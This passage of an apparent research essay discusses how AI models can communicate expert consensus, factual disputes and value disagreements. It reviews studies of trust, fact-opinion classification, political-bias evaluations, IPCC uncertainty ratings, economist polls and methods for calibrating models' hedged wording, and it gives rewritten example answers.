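Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to do little damage to trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In one comparison, people saw either a single figure of 116,000 or the same figure with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a range. Readers may see an exact range as a sign of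 care, while a phrase like "there is some uncertainty" leaves the amount unclear.

More recently, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and also found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. Of those studies, 23 showed no clear effect. The effect may still differ between people. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people trust a source less for admitting uncertainty when the evidence supports what they already believed. For example, a campaigner for a higher minimum wage may welcome a study that finds no job losses, and be annoyed when the source adds that other economists disagree.

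People will also supply their own explanation for why experts disagree if a text doesn't provide one. Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to explain disputes over 56 forecasts in seven fields. People with little education or little knowledge of the topic were the most likely to think the experts were incompetent. People who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to blame financial or ideological bias, while the most educated tended to blame the complexity or randomness of the subject.

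An answer that states only that "economists disagree about the minimum wage" may therefore lead some readers to think that economists are incompetent, and others to think that they were paid to reach their conclusions. Adding that studies compare different places and different sizes of increase would be more informative. It might also protect trust, though these experiments didn't test whether it does.

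### How far the findings apply to chat

Koehler's result probably applies best to chatbots. His participants read a short text with an accurate summary and a comment from each side, much like a chatbot answer that begins "most economists agree" and then gives a paragraph to each view. The mechanisms he proposes don't depend on a journalist. Readers can also fail to allow for how an assistant selected its arguments, perhaps more easily than they would with a newspaper, because newspaper readers know that reporters look for someone to disagree.

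But chatbot answers often don't mention specific people. A newspaper might quote a named doctor and a named campaigner, while the vaccine specimen refers only to "some parents" and "many scientists". Koehler cites research that found individual stories more persuasive than statistics, so an impersonal two-sided answer may do less damage than a vivid article. However, readers of an article can see that one speaker is a campaigner and discount that speaker's claim, while an assistant gives both claims in the same voice.

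The results on consensus messages probably carry over to an assistant's answers too, since a sentence such as "97% of climate scientists agree" can appear there unchanged. The message might work better there because the user asked the question. It might also work worse, since Većkalov and colleagues found it less effective for people who already knew it, and people who ask an assistant about climate change may have seen the figure before.

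The largest difference is that people can argue with a chatbot. In an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The experiment tested tailored evidence rather than a statement about expert agreement, so its results can't be compared directly with those for consensus messages. But it suggests that the small effects of a single consensus message don't reliably predict how much a whole conversation can change beliefs.

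Conversation also gives an assistant more chances to make mistakes. A user who hears that nearly all experts reject a link between vaccines and autism may reply, "What do the others say?" An accurate answer will consist almost entirely of minority arguments and may be longer than everything before it. Readers in Imundo and Rapp's study lowered their estimates of agreement after reading a contrarian view, and a weight-of-evidence statement helped when they read it afterwards. An assistant could reasonably end such an answer by repeating how few experts hold the view, even if it said so two messages earlier.

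## Whether value disagreements need separate treatment

Pearce and colleagues worried that a consensus figure about global warming would make political choices look as if scientists had already settled them. Saying "experts disagree about whether assisted dying should be legal" can mislead in a similar way, because it suggests that some profession is still working out the answer. Doctors know how often a prognosis is wrong, but they don't learn in training how much a dying person's choice should weigh against the protection of life.

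Saying that "experts disagree" also gives readers a poor idea of what to do next. Readers who hear this about the minimum wage can sensibly wait for better studies, but on assisted dying they may wait for a result that no study could provide, or adopt the priorities of whichever profession a survey covered.

### What a head count can show

A count of experts is evidence when the experts are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 100 economists answer a yes-or-no question, each independently has a 60% chance of being right, and they split 60 to 40. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are now

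(0.6 / 0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1.

Real economists read the same papers and share some mistakes, so the true odds would be far lower. If each economist had a 50% chance of being right, the ratio would be 1 and the count would provide no evidence. Anyone who relies on a count therefore needs some reason to think the experts are right more than half the time.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is sound where the world has regularities to learn and experts get feedback over long practice. Doctors get some feedback on their prognoses, but nobody gets such feedback on how to weigh choice against the protection of life. A survey showing that 60% of doctors support assisted dying would still help a parliament, which needs to know whether enough doctors would take part.

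People who build tests for AI sometimes settle disagreements by majority vote because they need a single correct label. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, when experts disagree deeply but reasonably about how to grade an answer, a larger group considers the answer and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The resulting label doesn't show that reasonable experts disagreed.

### How well people tell facts from opinions

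An assistant would have less need to point out value disagreements if readers could recognise them unaided. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* describes a 2018 survey that asked 5,035 American adults to classify statements, including five factual ones, which evidence could prove or disprove, and five opinions, which reflect someone's values and beliefs. Most people classified at least three of the five correctly in each group, but random guessing would achieve that in either group half the time.

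People's politics affected how they sorted the statements. Pew counted it as an opinion that a $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called that claim factual. Nearly nine in ten Democrats correctly classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. When people mistook a factual statement for an opinion, they usually disagreed with it, so calling something an opinion may partly be a way of rejecting it.

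Because Pew used only two main categories, an unresolved expert dispute and a value disagreement can both be classed as "opinion". The minimum wage claim is largely about cause and effect, which economists can study, although "essential" and "health" also involve judgements about what matters. The Democrats who called the claim factual were therefore not entirely wrong, and an assistant that labelled it "a matter of opinion" would hide the part that research could help answer.

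### Which moral claims people call true

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton students how strongly they agreed with 26 statements and whether each was true, false or an opinion. The table shows some of the results.

| Statement | Average agreement (1–6) | Called it true |
|---|---|---|
| Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 5.78 | 98% |
| Humans evolved from more primitive primates | 5.28 | 68% |
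| Opening fire on a crowd is wrong | 5.79 | 68% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% |

The students were as ready to call the claim that shooting into a crowd is wrong true as they were to call evolution true, but they treated abortion and assisted death almost entirely as matters of opinion. They also agreed strongly with several statements about taste without calling them true, so they weren't using "true" just to mean "I strongly agree". In a second experiment, 76 people said whether each statement could have a correct answer. 83% said yes for the claim that robbing a bank is wrong, compared with 17% for the claim that assisted death is permissible.

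Pölzler and Wright (2019) report in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* that later studies have found the same mixture. They also describe experiments in which people came to see moral claims as more objective after learning that others widely accepted them. If the reverse also holds, an assistant that reports a moral dispute as evenly split may lead some readers to conclude that the question has no answer.

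Pölzler and Wright doubt that many of these studies measured what they were meant to measure. Someone who says that neither party "need be mistaken" may only mean that the question is difficult. In their own study, *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), they explained to participants the difference between judging an act and describing the nature of morality, then offered a wider range of positions. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. In the review, they report that such answers made up 87% of responses on abstract tasks and 92% on concrete ones. But these figures include the view that God's will determines right and wrong, and people who hold that view would hardly say that moral questions have no correct answer.

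### Why "value" doesn't mean "open"

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, and philosophers haven't settled the matter. If the realists are right, there may be a correct answer on assisted dying, in which case at least one of the House of Commons' two opposite votes was a mistake.

An assistant that writes "There is no right answer, because it depends on your values" has sided with moral anti-realists. The sentence "People who agree on the medical facts still disagree about this" is compatible with both moral realism and anti-realism. The rewritten specimen answer began "That depends mainly on values", which a reader could easily take to mean the reader's own values. A safer opening would have been that people disagree mainly because they give different weight to choice and to protecting life.

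Some moral claims are also as widely accepted as any fact. The students in Goodwin and Darley's study agreed as strongly that opening fire on a crowd is wrong as they did about where Boston is. An answer that presented "several perspectives" on whether slavery was wrong would misrepresent the question as badly as the vaccine specimen does. So an assistant has to judge both what kind of question it is answering and how much people agree on the answer.

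Agreement doesn't prove a claim, whether moral or factual. Many societies once accepted slavery, and scientists have agreed on false theories. The main difference is that a new measurement can overturn a factual consensus, while people who argue against a moral consensus usually have to appeal to other moral beliefs, such as the belief that everyone's suffering matters.

### Splitting a mixed question

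Goodwin and Darley distinguish debates about the means to an agreed end, which evidence could in principle resolve, from debates about the ends themselves. Many political questions involve both. A writer can separate the two by listing the claims each side relies on, then asking whether evidence could show each claim to be false and, if it did, whether the people who rely on that claim would change their minds about the policy.

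The death penalty question mixes facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions with judgements about what murderers deserve and what the state may do. A simple formula shows how the two combine. Suppose each execution prevents *d* murders, and a share *e* of the people executed are innocent. Someone who is willing to weigh these outcomes against each other will support the death penalty if

*d* > *we* + *v*(1 − *e*).

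Here *w* is how bad it is for the state to execute an innocent person, and *v* is how bad it is to execute a guilty one, both measured relative to one murder. Researchers can try to estimate *d* and *e*, but they cannot get *w* and *v* from studying crime. The table uses invented values. It assumes that 2% of the people executed are innocent and that executing an innocent person is ten times as bad as a murder.

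| View of executing a guilty person | *v* | Murders each execution must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Much less bad than a murder | 0.2 | more than 0.40 |
| As bad as a murder | 1 | more than 1.18 |
| Good in itself, because murderers deserve it | −1 | none |
| Never permissible | no finite value | no number is enough |

If a perfect study found that each execution prevents exactly one murder, a person who thinks executing the guilty is much less bad than murder would support the death penalty, and one who thinks it is equally bad would oppose it. Both could accept the study, and both might change their minds if a later one gave a different figure. An answer that reflects these differences could read:

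Researchers haven't settled whether executions deter murder, partly because executions are rare. Later evidence has also cleared some people sentenced to death. Both points matter to people who judge the death penalty by its effects. Others believe that murderers deserve to die, or that the state must never kill a prisoner, and would believe this whatever the research found.

This answer is as calm as the specimens, and it tells readers which part of their own view depends on evidence.

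### Where the split fails

Goodwin and Darley's examples of questions about means include whether low taxes are an efficient way to achieve a just and productive society. Economists can measure productivity, but they have to decide what a just society is before they can measure progress towards one. Philosophers call "just", "cruel" and "courageous" thick concepts because each describes and evaluates at the same time.

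"Harm" often works the same way. "Does assisted dying harm patients?" sounds like a medical question, and doctors can report how much pain patients have and how much longer they would probably have lived. But medical facts alone don't settle whether an earlier death harms someone who wants it. A writer can often avoid the problem by reporting the pain and the lost time separately, without using the word "harm".

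A writer may not always be able to replace a word such as "cruel" with a factual description without slightly changing the question. The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the outlook behind such a word might be unable to tell which new cases it applies to. If so, no list of injuries and intentions will match "cruel" exactly.

People can also disagree about which claims are factual and which are value judgments. Some opponents of abortion regard the claim that a fetus is a person as a fact of biology, while many of their critics regard it as a moral claim. Values affect factual research too. A study of the minimum wage can measure jobs, hours or family incomes, and the choice depends partly on what the researchers think is important. A careful answer can name the measure used so that readers can at least see the choice.

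### What developers' tests of political bias measure

AI companies test whether their models treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether one answer is better or the two are similarly helpful. Under Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%.

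Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores show that most of the models gave both sides about the same help. That is a reasonable aim when people disagree about values, but the scores don't measure whether both sides deserved the same help, so they can rank a worse model higher. Suppose a test has 120 topics about values and 30 on which the evidence strongly favours one side. A model that is even-handed on every value topic, but makes a visibly weaker case for the 30 false claims, scores 80%. A model that favours one side on a fifth of the value topics, but defends false claims as well as true ones, scores 84%.

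Anthropic tells the grader to consider accuracy when it compares explanations and analyses. But if accuracy makes one answer better than the other, the pair counts as uneven, so this instruction doesn't solve the problem.

How much this affects Anthropic's results depends on the topics. A Hacker News commenter, in a discussion copied on the site frontpage, wrote that the topics include the claims that climate change is mainly natural and that Joe Biden won the 2020 election illegitimately. Anthropic could fairly reply that a student preparing for a debate may need an essay for either side, and that writing one isn't an endorsement. This reply is weaker for prompts that ask what research supports a position, because an honest answer will sometimes include much more research for one side.

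Two equally empty answers can also look even-handed. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs as a grader, including ones in which an answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude, as a grader, failed them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds a separate helpfulness score to catch empty answers, and also penalises long answers that list facts for both sides but never assess them. On a value question, an assessment can explain which priorities lead to which conclusion without giving a verdict.

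OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, especially when the wording was liberal.

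OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a plain "no" on whether vaccines cause autism needn't lower a model's score. A test of pure symmetry lacks this condition. But OpenAI's grader has to decide whether the condition holds, and it could penalise a correct answer if it wrongly judged the evidence on vaccines to be evenly divided. OpenAI reports results by wording and type of fault, but doesn't compare settled questions, live disputes and value disagreements.

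### Covering the range of reasonable answers

Some researchers want models to show what they call Overton pluralism, which means covering the range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures:

coverage = matching views / all views in the human reference set

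validity = matching views / all views in the model's answer.

Suppose people hold four main views on assisted dying, and a model lists five views, three of which match. Its coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 60% (three of five). A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, but its validity would fall if it included views that nobody holds.

The result depends on which views are in the reference set. If the set includes every view that people support, an answer about vaccines must include the claim that they cause autism to get full coverage. If it includes only defensible views, someone has to decide which views are defensible. Neither measure depends on how much weight the answer gives each view, so an answer could devote one sentence to the scientific consensus and a page to its critics and still get a perfect score.

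*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* avoids much of this problem by testing only value questions. For example, its questions cover whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. One format gave each side a short paragraph, then acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between opposing sides on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that argued for the reader's own side.

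The two-sided format that misleads readers about vaccines therefore seems to work well for disputes about values, at least in that both sides like it. The ratings don't measure whether readers understood why the sides disagree or noticed factual mistakes.

An answer can also cover competing values and still reach a conclusion. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined models' explanations of difficult medical decisions. The models scored an average of 0.86 for discussing values on both sides before recommending one option, but 0.61 for giving them balanced emphasis. This suggests that they may write more about the values that support their choice. A patient who sees which values count against a recommendation can reject it without disputing the medical claims.

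### One method for settled and contested policies

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a "delegate", a model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how each result would affect the person in the short and long term, then chose the better one. An expert consensus supported some of the policies, such as restricting carbon emissions, but not others, such as increasing immigration.

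On policies with an expert consensus, considering long-term interests moved the votes towards that consensus. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the same method moved votes towards the model's default answer, the one it gives when it isn't representing anyone. GPT-4o's agreement with its own default rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% among the same invented voters. A model's judgement about what is good for people can therefore reflect expert knowledge on one question and the model's own default on another.

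The models are old, and the study measured votes, not tone. Every model's default matched the expert view on the consensus policies, so the models may have been moving towards their own defaults in both cases. Fulay and colleagues sorted the policies by whether experts agree, which put the minimum wage in the same group as questions mostly about values. Better evidence about jobs might justify moving some votes on the minimum wage, but it wouldn't settle how much a voter should care about low-paid workers compared with small businesses.

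## Ways to convey how contested a question is

Once an assistant knows how contested a question is, it has to tell the reader. It can do this in an opening sentence, with numbers, through the layout of the answer or with a graphic. The table compares seven methods.

| Method | What it conveys | What the writer has to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence on the state of opinion | Whether the question is settled, disputed or about values | Which of these it is | Doesn't show how large a majority is |
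| Attribution with proportions | How opinion divides | A recent survey of the right experts | Few questions have one |
| Separate ratings for evidence and agreement | Whether doubt comes from thin evidence or from a split | The research literature as a whole | Has no place for values |
| Poll weighted by confidence | How opinion divides, with more weight for people who feel sure | Each expert's vote and confidence | Rewards overconfidence |
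| Space in proportion to standing | Which views matter most | The standing of each view | Leaves too little room to explain small minorities |
| Label or graphic | The category or the split, at a glance | The same as a sentence or a survey | Often disappears when someone copies the text |
| What evidence would change the picture | What kind of dispute it is | What each side's view rests on | A writer can set an impossible standard |

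An opening sentence about how contested the question is conveys the most for its length. It works for all three example questions, requires no survey and is usually kept when the text is copied. But "economists disagree" is true whether a field is split 90 to 10 or 50 to 50, so figures help where they exist.

Giving each view space in proportion to its expert support works better as a supplement to other methods. If 3% of experts hold a view, a strictly proportional 200-word answer would give it six words, too few to explain it. In Schmid and colleagues' experiments, giving the majority more speakers also didn't reliably protect viewers' attitudes.

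A good way to show what type of dispute a question involves is to say what evidence would change the answer. This distinguishes a question like the minimum wage, which is largely about facts, from one like assisted dying, which is largely about values. A writer can also misuse such a statement, as the CDC did when it objected that studies had never ruled out a link between vaccines and autism.

### Rating evidence and agreement separately

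A claim can be doubtful because there is little evidence or because experts read the evidence differently. The IPCC asks its authors to rate evidence and expert agreement separately, using the method in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' (2010) *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

A team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in a nine-cell grid, which is shaded darker towards robust evidence and high agreement. The team can then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If it can estimate the finding's probability, it may instead use a likelihood term such as "very likely", although readers tend to interpret these terms as closer to even odds than the authors intend.

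When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors give only those two ratings and no confidence level. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as a fact. *ClimateX* (2023) quotes both kinds of wording from a later IPCC report. One example is that it is "unequivocal" that humans have caused warming. The other is that past projections of warming broadly match later observations, which is rated "limited evidence, high agreement".

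The two ratings are more informative than the confidence level. "Limited evidence, high agreement" and "robust evidence, low agreement" could both lead to medium confidence, but a reader would want more research in the first case and an explanation of the split in the second. Under the guidance, authors also should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. That rule would help with the earlier example of ten economists, who might all share the same doubt or be split into two confident camps.

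If an effect could go in either direction, authors should also describe the conditions or evidence for each. For the minimum wage, one such condition is how much employers compete for workers.

The scheme is harder to use outside a large assessment. Its two ratings overlap, because conflicting studies make the evidence less consistent and tend to reduce agreement. The guidance warns that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussion. It also requires a "traceable account" of the reasons for each rating. A chatbot that answers in seconds does none of this unless its developer builds it in. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* tries to adapt the scheme to policy research, but a rating of evidence could not cover whether assisted dying should be legal.

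The official vocabulary can also make sentences hard to read. In a presentation, IPCC chair Skea (2025) gives an example of "over-enthusiastic use of likelihood language", in which emissions pledges are described as "not consistent with cost-effective mitigation trajectories" of a stated likelihood. Readers have to work out what the pledges fail to match before they learn how likely anything is.

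### Polls of experts

The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago, regularly polls over 80 economists on its US and European panels. They vote on a statement, rate their confidence in the vote and can add a comment. The center publishes the results both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

The weighting can reverse a majority. Suppose six economists agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 4 out of 10, and four disagree, each with a confidence of 9. A plain count gives 60% agreement. The weighted share is

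(6 × 4) / (6 × 4 + 4 × 9) = 24 / 60 = 40%.

Weighting economists' answers by their confidence is an improvement if confident economists are more likely to be right, and a mistake if they are merely bolder. A weighted figure of 40% also doesn't mean that 40% of economists agree, so an assistant that quotes one should say it is weighted, or use the plain count.

Confidence ratings are useful because panellists differ in how much they know about a question. One poll asked whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. One panellist, Carol Propper, said she didn't know enough about wage levels and employment patterns to answer. A plain count gives such a panellist the same weight as a labour economist. Ten of the 48 economists listed didn't answer at all, so a careful report would also state how many did.

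The wording of a poll can create or hide disagreement. Two economists who expect the same job losses might vote differently if they disagree about how many states count as "many". Since September 2022, the panels have used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. This makes new polls easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with old ones.

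The $15 poll also asked whether tying the minimum wage to local conditions would be "preferable" to the current system. Karl Whelan agreed, but called this a personal opinion on an ultimately political issue. An answer shouldn't present a panel's view on what is preferable as a finding about employment.

Recent figures on the minimum wage depend heavily on who collects them. The Employment Policies Institute, which opposes large increases, surveyed 166 economists in March and April 2026. Most were academic labour economists, according to The Washington Stand's *Survey of Economists Finds Solid Opposition to Huge Minimum Wage Hikes* (2026). Up to 95% predicted that a minimum wage above $20 an hour would mean fewer jobs for young people, according to Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices*. But the campaign group Business for a Fair Minimum Wage (2026) quotes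 a study by Justin Wiltshire and colleagues that found "no disemployment" from minimum wages of $15 and higher.

Both figures could be correct, since one is a forecast for young workers under very high minimum wages and the other measures the effects of past increases. But an assistant that cited only one would make the field look much more united than it is. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), which is sympathetic to the case against increases, acknowledges two recent studies by Arindrajit Dube and coauthors that found little or no effect on jobs.

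Research is also continuing, and in October 2026 Clemens, Edwards and colleagues published *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls*, on California's $20 minimum wage for fast food workers. A synthetic control is an artificial comparison group that researchers build by combining places that didn't have the increase. The number in the title gives some idea of how many ways there are to choose a comparison group, and that choice is one of the main things economists disagree about.

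### Labels and graphics

A bar divided into "agree", "uncertain" and "disagree" can show a split faster than a sentence can, and it keeps information that an average loses. A one-word label such as "settled" or "disputed" takes even less space, but it puts each question in a single category. The death penalty, for example, needs one label for whether it deters crime and another for what murderers deserve.

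Labels can also mislead when they appear on only some answers. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. An assistant that labels only disputed questions could similarly make people more likely to believe its answers to any disputed questions it fails to label.

A graphic disappears when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud, and often when someone pastes the text into an email. It also wouldn't cancel the effect of a two-sided layout, which misled Koehler's participants even when they could see the votes. A developer who wants a graphic should state what it shows in the first sentence and drop the layout that contradicts it.

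### The three answers, rewritten

The answers below combine an opening statement, dated figures and a sentence on what further evidence could do. They keep the calm tone of the original examples. Bold type marks the words that show how contested the question is.

> **No. Nearly all researchers who have studied the question reject a link between vaccines and autism.** In 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 major studies and found no causal link. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says studies have not ruled out a link, but **few specialists** see this as a reason for doubt. Experts would look again if several large studies found more autism in vaccinated children than in similar unvaccinated ones.

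> **Economists disagree about this**, and much depends on the size of the increase. When a panel of leading US economists considered a higher federal minimum more than ten years ago, 38% agreed that it would make jobs noticeably harder to find for low-skilled workers, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. Most economists expect losses if the minimum rises far enough, but they disagree about how far that is. **Better comparisons between similar places could narrow the dispute.**

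> **People disagree about assisted dying mainly because they give different weight to a dying person's choice and to the protection of life.** Some facts matter too, such as how well doctors can predict a death and how often vulnerable people come under pressure. **Better evidence on these would change some minds but would not end the dispute.** In September 2026 the British House of Commons rejected a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales by 286 votes to 270.

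The vaccine answer gives a count of studies instead of a percentage of experts. "Nearly all" is based on official reviews and statements by medical and scientific bodies, and a precise share would require a survey of specialists. The assisted dying answer cites a vote to show how evenly one country's legislators were divided, but the number isn't evidence about who is right.

The percentages in the minimum wage answer come from the poll that Koehler used and add up to 101 because of rounding. They are old, but the answer includes their age, and neither side of the campaign assembled the panel.

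| Number of words | Original specimen | Short rewrite (given earlier) | Rewrite with figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 46 | 31 | 73 |
| Minimum wage | 44 | 42 | 77 |
| Assisted dying | 37 | 39 | 81 |
| Total | 127 | 112 | 231 |

Only about a quarter of the words in the new answers are in bold. The short rewrites stated how contested each question was in fewer words than the originals, so the added length comes almost entirely from figures and reasons. Sceptical readers can check these, but readers who want a quick answer may not need them.

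### What the extra information costs

The new answers are 82% longer than the originals, and Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length can raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement. An assistant could give the short version first and supply the figures when the user asks, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

Readers may also stop noticing a sentence that appears in every answer. Hospital computers alert doctors to possible problems with a prescription, and Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported in a 2006 review that doctors had overridden between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts didn't apply to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable. A note about expert opinion would become just as easy to ignore if it appeared even when someone asked for the capital of Australia. But an assistant that omits the note too often brings back the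 problem of the missing label. A sensible compromise is to state how contested a question is whenever an ordinary reader might wonder, even if experts agree.

Exact figures can suggest more precision than a poll supports. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people usually hear a round number as an approximation and take a number such as 52 to be exact. In a poll of 40 economists, one changed vote moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. A fairer summary of the old minimum wage poll than "38%, 36% and 27%" would be "roughly equal numbers agreed and disagreed, and about a quarter were uncertain". It would still show that neither side had a large majority.

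Figures also go out of date, as the two opposite votes on assisted dying show. An assistant that answers from memory can't know about a vote or poll held after its training. Searching for the latest figure and giving its date can help, but a search that returns a campaign group's survey first could make the answer worse.

### Fitting a model's wording to its confidence

Researchers have made some progress on linguistic calibration, which would at least stop models from sounding equally sure of everything. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) try to make a model's wording match its confidence without retraining it.

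1. A strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a set of instructions for another model. In the most successful version, the instructions describe the second model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges.
2. The developer gives these to the second model as a system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation.
3. The model answers the user's question, adding hedges where it is unsure.

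To score an answer, the researchers split it into separate claims. They estimate the model's confidence in each by generating 20 more answers to the same question and checking how far they support it. Another model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. The score is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model states one claim flatly (1.0) with a confidence of 0.95, and hedges another (0.4) with a confidence of 0.7. The gaps between wording and confidence are 0.05 and 0.3, which average 0.175, so the score is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825.

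The researchers tested 16 models on 10 sets of questions, averaging the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. Without special instructions, most models scored around 0.5 or lower, and they often used no hedges even when very unsure. MetaFaith raised scores by up to 61%. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with MetaFaith. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

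The score can't show on its own whether a model has learned to vary its tone or has replaced one even tone with another. A model that sounds fully certain about everything gets 0.5, because its score on each claim equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 when every confidence level counts equally. A model that words every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would get 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by an average of 0.25. That matches GPT-4o mini's result with MetaFaith, even though such uniform wording would carry no information about the model's confidence.

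*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with more direct control. The method rewrites an answer after the model produces it.

1. The model answers a question 20 times. The system groups answers with the same meaning and takes one from the largest group.
2. It estimates the model's confidence. In the most successful version, this comes from the size of the largest group, so 14 matching answers out of 20 give 70%.
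3. It corrects that estimate, using questions with known answers to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
4. It looks up five hedges that convey roughly the corrected level. The list comes from several language models, and three smaller models have rated how confident each hedge sounds.
5. Another model rewrites the answer using those hedges as a guide.

The correction in step 3 uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*. If *p* is the original confidence, then

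corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

For example, if a model is usually too confident, the system might learn *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.85. A confidence of 70% would then become about 50%, and the rewritten answer would sound much less sure.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five models and three sets of questions. They measured the average gap between how confident the wording sounded and how often the answers were correct. The most successful version shrank the gap by 45% to 59% when the correction came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different set. Telling the models to hedge worked less well. Language models judged how confident the wording sounded, though the researchers also compared these judgments with human ratings.

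Even if a model uses hedges differently from people, its users could in principle learn how it uses them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model, they calculated the average confidence behind each marker, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely", and checked whether that average stayed the same on different questions.

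A marker such as "perhaps" often didn't reflect the same level of confidence across different kinds of questions. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting confidence from a marker was 0.11 on questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers all corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so "perhaps" and "it is likely" meant nearly the same thing.

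Most models ranked their markers in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out sentences without a marker. A user might therefore learn that an unhedged answer is safer, but would learn much less from which hedge the model chose.

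When Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style instruction on four models, the levels of confidence behind different markers moved closer together in all four. This fits the worry that such instructions can raise the score by making a model sound moderately unsure more often.

### A training signal for expert disagreement

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would match wording to the model's confidence or its chance of being right, not to how divided experts are. Suppose a model is asked 20 times whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment and answers "yes" 19 times. A method that estimates confidence from repeated answers would put it at 95% and favour firm wording, although economists are split. Likewise, a model that consistently favours legal assisted dying would sound almost certain about a value judgement.

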